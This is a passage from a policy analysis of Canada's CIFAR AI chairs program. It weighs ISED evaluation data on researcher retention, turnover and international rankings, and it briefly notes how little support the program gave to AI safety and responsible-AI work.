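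Respondents who considered a job may not have received an offer, and those who turned one down may have stayed for family, colleagues or a good university post rather than for the chair. The 61% is therefore better read as a rough upper limit on the share of respondents whom the award kept in Canada or drew there. The true share could be higher, since having a chair may have kept a few people from looking abroad at all.

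The share of chairs who had considered a post abroad was higher in phase one, at 75% (39 of 52) in the 2022 evaluation. The drop in phase two could be due to chance, because the samples are small, or phase two may have given more of its awards to people who were already settled.

The 42% figure measures the program's effect on research rather than on where researchers live. Someone who said a project depended on CIFAR might still have stayed in Canada without the funding and worked on something else. Most of the other respondents said the scope, quality or timing of their work would have suffered. CIFAR was rarely their only source of funding, though. In the 2022 survey, 43 of 51 respondents also had money from the federal granting councils.

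All three answers come from people judging a program that pays them, some of whom would soon need a renewal. In 2022 ISED warned that respondents who ran the program or benefited from it might be too positive. The phase-two evaluation has no such warning. It lists two limitations: some projects were too young to judge, and many other federal AI programs were running at the same time, which made it hard to isolate the strategy's effect. To deal with the second problem, the evaluators say they explored the strategy's specific impact with "various ecosystem stakeholders," which means they asked the people involved.

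There was also no comparison group. CIFAR could build one from its nomination files. If enough nominees narrowly missed out, CIFAR could compare the share of them still in Canada five years later with the share among those who narrowly succeeded. The survey could also have asked chairs whether they had held a firm foreign offer and what they would have done without the award.

### The case from the people involved

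Interviewees also told ISED that the chairs and institutes had created a critical mass of researchers, which attracts students and other researchers, and that companies then set up close to the talent. If they are right, a survey of individual chairs would understate the program's effect, because one professor who stays makes it easier to recruit the next. In 2022, interviewees had described a reverse brain drain, with Canadians coming home for the new opportunities.

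This account is believable, and chairs' spending supports part of it. In the 2022 evaluation, ISED examined chair spending at one institute from January 2019 to March 2021. Chairs there spent 42% on students' pay and training and 40% on salary supplements for themselves. At the average 2018 award of about $207,000 a year, 40% would give a professor roughly $83,000 in extra pay, enough to affect a decision about a job. At the May 2026 average of $114,000, it would give about $46,000. If the split is still similar, the smaller awards have weakened one of the program's most direct ways of keeping people.

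It's harder to say how much of the critical mass the program created. Interviewees in 2022 also credited the presence of Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Richard Sutton, the chance to hold a joint post in industry, and Canada being a pleasant place to live. The three scientists had made their names in Canada long before 2017, so the program may have built successfully on an advantage the country already had.

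### Who came and who left

The institutes have cited departures to the AI company xAI and to ETH Zurich and MIT as evidence that Canada is losing talent. CIFAR can point to arrivals such as the two researchers from New York University who became chairs in May 2026. Both lists are weak evidence, because the institutes had a reason to stress departures when they were asking for money and CIFAR has a reason to publicize its recruits.

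The destinations suggest where a chair could make a difference. A research award can plausibly help a Canadian university compete with MIT or ETH Zurich, which offer the same kind of job. It is much less likely to help against a well-funded AI company, because a supplement of some tens of thousands of dollars won't come close to matching the pay or the computing power.

The chair counts give a rough idea of turnover. The program had 113 chairs in 2021–22 and made 48 new appointments between October 2022 and May 2026. Without departures it would have had 161 chairs, but CIFAR reported 143. If ISED and CIFAR counted the same way, about 18 people left the program in four years, or 3% to 4% a year.

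That doesn't look like an exodus, but judging whether it is low would require a figure for similar professors without chairs. About 13 of the 18 left after March 2024, when many first terms were ending. Some of them may have retired or lost their award without leaving the country. The survey probably missed most people who had left, since it went to 120 people, close to the number of chairs at the time.

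### Canada's falling share of elite researchers

The worst-looking figure in the evaluation is the drop in Canada's share of the world's most elite AI researchers, from 10% in 2019 to 3% in 2022. Canada fell from second place, behind the United States, to sixth. The figures come from MacroPolo, a research group at the Paulson Institute, a think tank in Chicago.

MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) treats researchers with papers accepted by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, as roughly the top 20% of the field. Its "most elite" group, about the top 2%, is made up of researchers with one of the few papers that the conference chose for oral presentation. ISED describes this group as the top 0.5%, which doesn't match MacroPolo's description.

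MacroPolo (2019) counted only 113 such authors at the 2018 conference. In a group of that size, 10% is 11 people and 3% is three or four, so a couple of successful papers from one laboratory could change a country's rank. The conference accepted nearly twice as many papers in 2022 as in 2019, so the later group may have been larger, but it was probably still small enough for luck to affect the ranking.

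The same data suggest that Canada was keeping fewer of the people it trained. Hemmadi (2024) reports in *Canada may be losing ground in AI research race, analysis suggests* that half of the elite researchers who did their graduate studies in Canada were still there in 2019, and a quarter had moved to the United States. In 2022, 37.5% were in Canada and 43.8% in the United States. The 2022 percentages match six and seven people out of 16, so this finding, too, may be based on very few people.

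Elissa Strome of CIFAR told Hemmadi that the data mainly reflected the rise of China, whose share grew from almost nothing to 12%. This explains the American figures well. If China had taken its 12% proportionally from every other country, the US share would have fallen from 65% to about 57%, which is what happened. Canada's share would have fallen from 10% to about 9%, so China's rise accounts for only about one of the seven percentage points that Canada lost. Strome also said that the results might give only a partial picture, and that Canada "can't let up" in recruiting and keeping talent.

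The fall is weak evidence against the renewal because the conference took place in late 2022, only weeks after CIFAR named the first chairs of phase two. By the following March, CIFAR had used just $10.4 million of the $160 million. The figures are better evidence about phase one. The number of chairs rose from 80 in 2019–20 to 121 in 2022–23 while Canada's share of this elite group shrank, so adding chairs doesn't guarantee Canada a stronger position in that group.

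Canada ranks higher on broader measures. CIFAR's *Deloitte report Canada leads the world in AI talent concentration* (2023) publicized a Deloitte finding that Canadian researchers published more AI papers per person in 2022 than those of any other G7 country. ISED ranks Canada second in the world on papers per person in 2024. A country can rank high on such measures even if few of its researchers wrote the most celebrated papers. None of these rankings covers the chairs separately, and they are a small part of Canada's AI workforce.

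### The "third highest impact" claim

In the December 2025 ministerial briefing, ISED gave the chairs their most favourable ranking. It called them, per researcher, the "third highest impact AI research group in the world," behind Google and the Max Planck Institute for Informatics in Germany and ahead of Meta, MIT, Oxford, Stanford and Tsinghua.

ISED gives no source or method alongside the claim. "Impact" in such rankings usually means citations, but ISED doesn't confirm that in the briefing, or state which years the ranking covers or how the members of each group were chosen. Nobody can reproduce the result without those details.

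Even if the arithmetic is right, the comparison favours the chairs because CIFAR selects them as current or likely future leaders, whereas a university or company employs people with a wide range of records. A fairer comparison would set the chairs against the 120 or so strongest AI researchers at Stanford and MIT combined. A few famous members can also raise a per-person average considerably, and the chairs have included Bengio and Sutton. The ranking may show that CIFAR picks strong researchers, but many of them were strong before they had a chair, and most would presumably have kept publishing without one.

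### Room for AI safety

ISED's evaluation only briefly covers AI safety, the effort to make AI systems beneficial and limit the harm they do, mainly as one of the new directions that flexible five-year funding let chairs take. In the survey, 65% of chairs said that CIFAR's networks and programs had influenced the direction of their research. But ISED doesn't count the chairs who moved into safety or describe what they achieved there.

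That flexibility didn't extend to international work on responsible AI, and CIFAR and its partners had to pay for part of this work themselves. Interviewees described an "extraordinary internationalization of the discourse around AI" during phase two, and CIFAR staff and others said taking part in it had become essential. ISED's evaluators recommended that the department look for ways to give CIFAR dedicated support for international partnerships in areas such as responsible AI.
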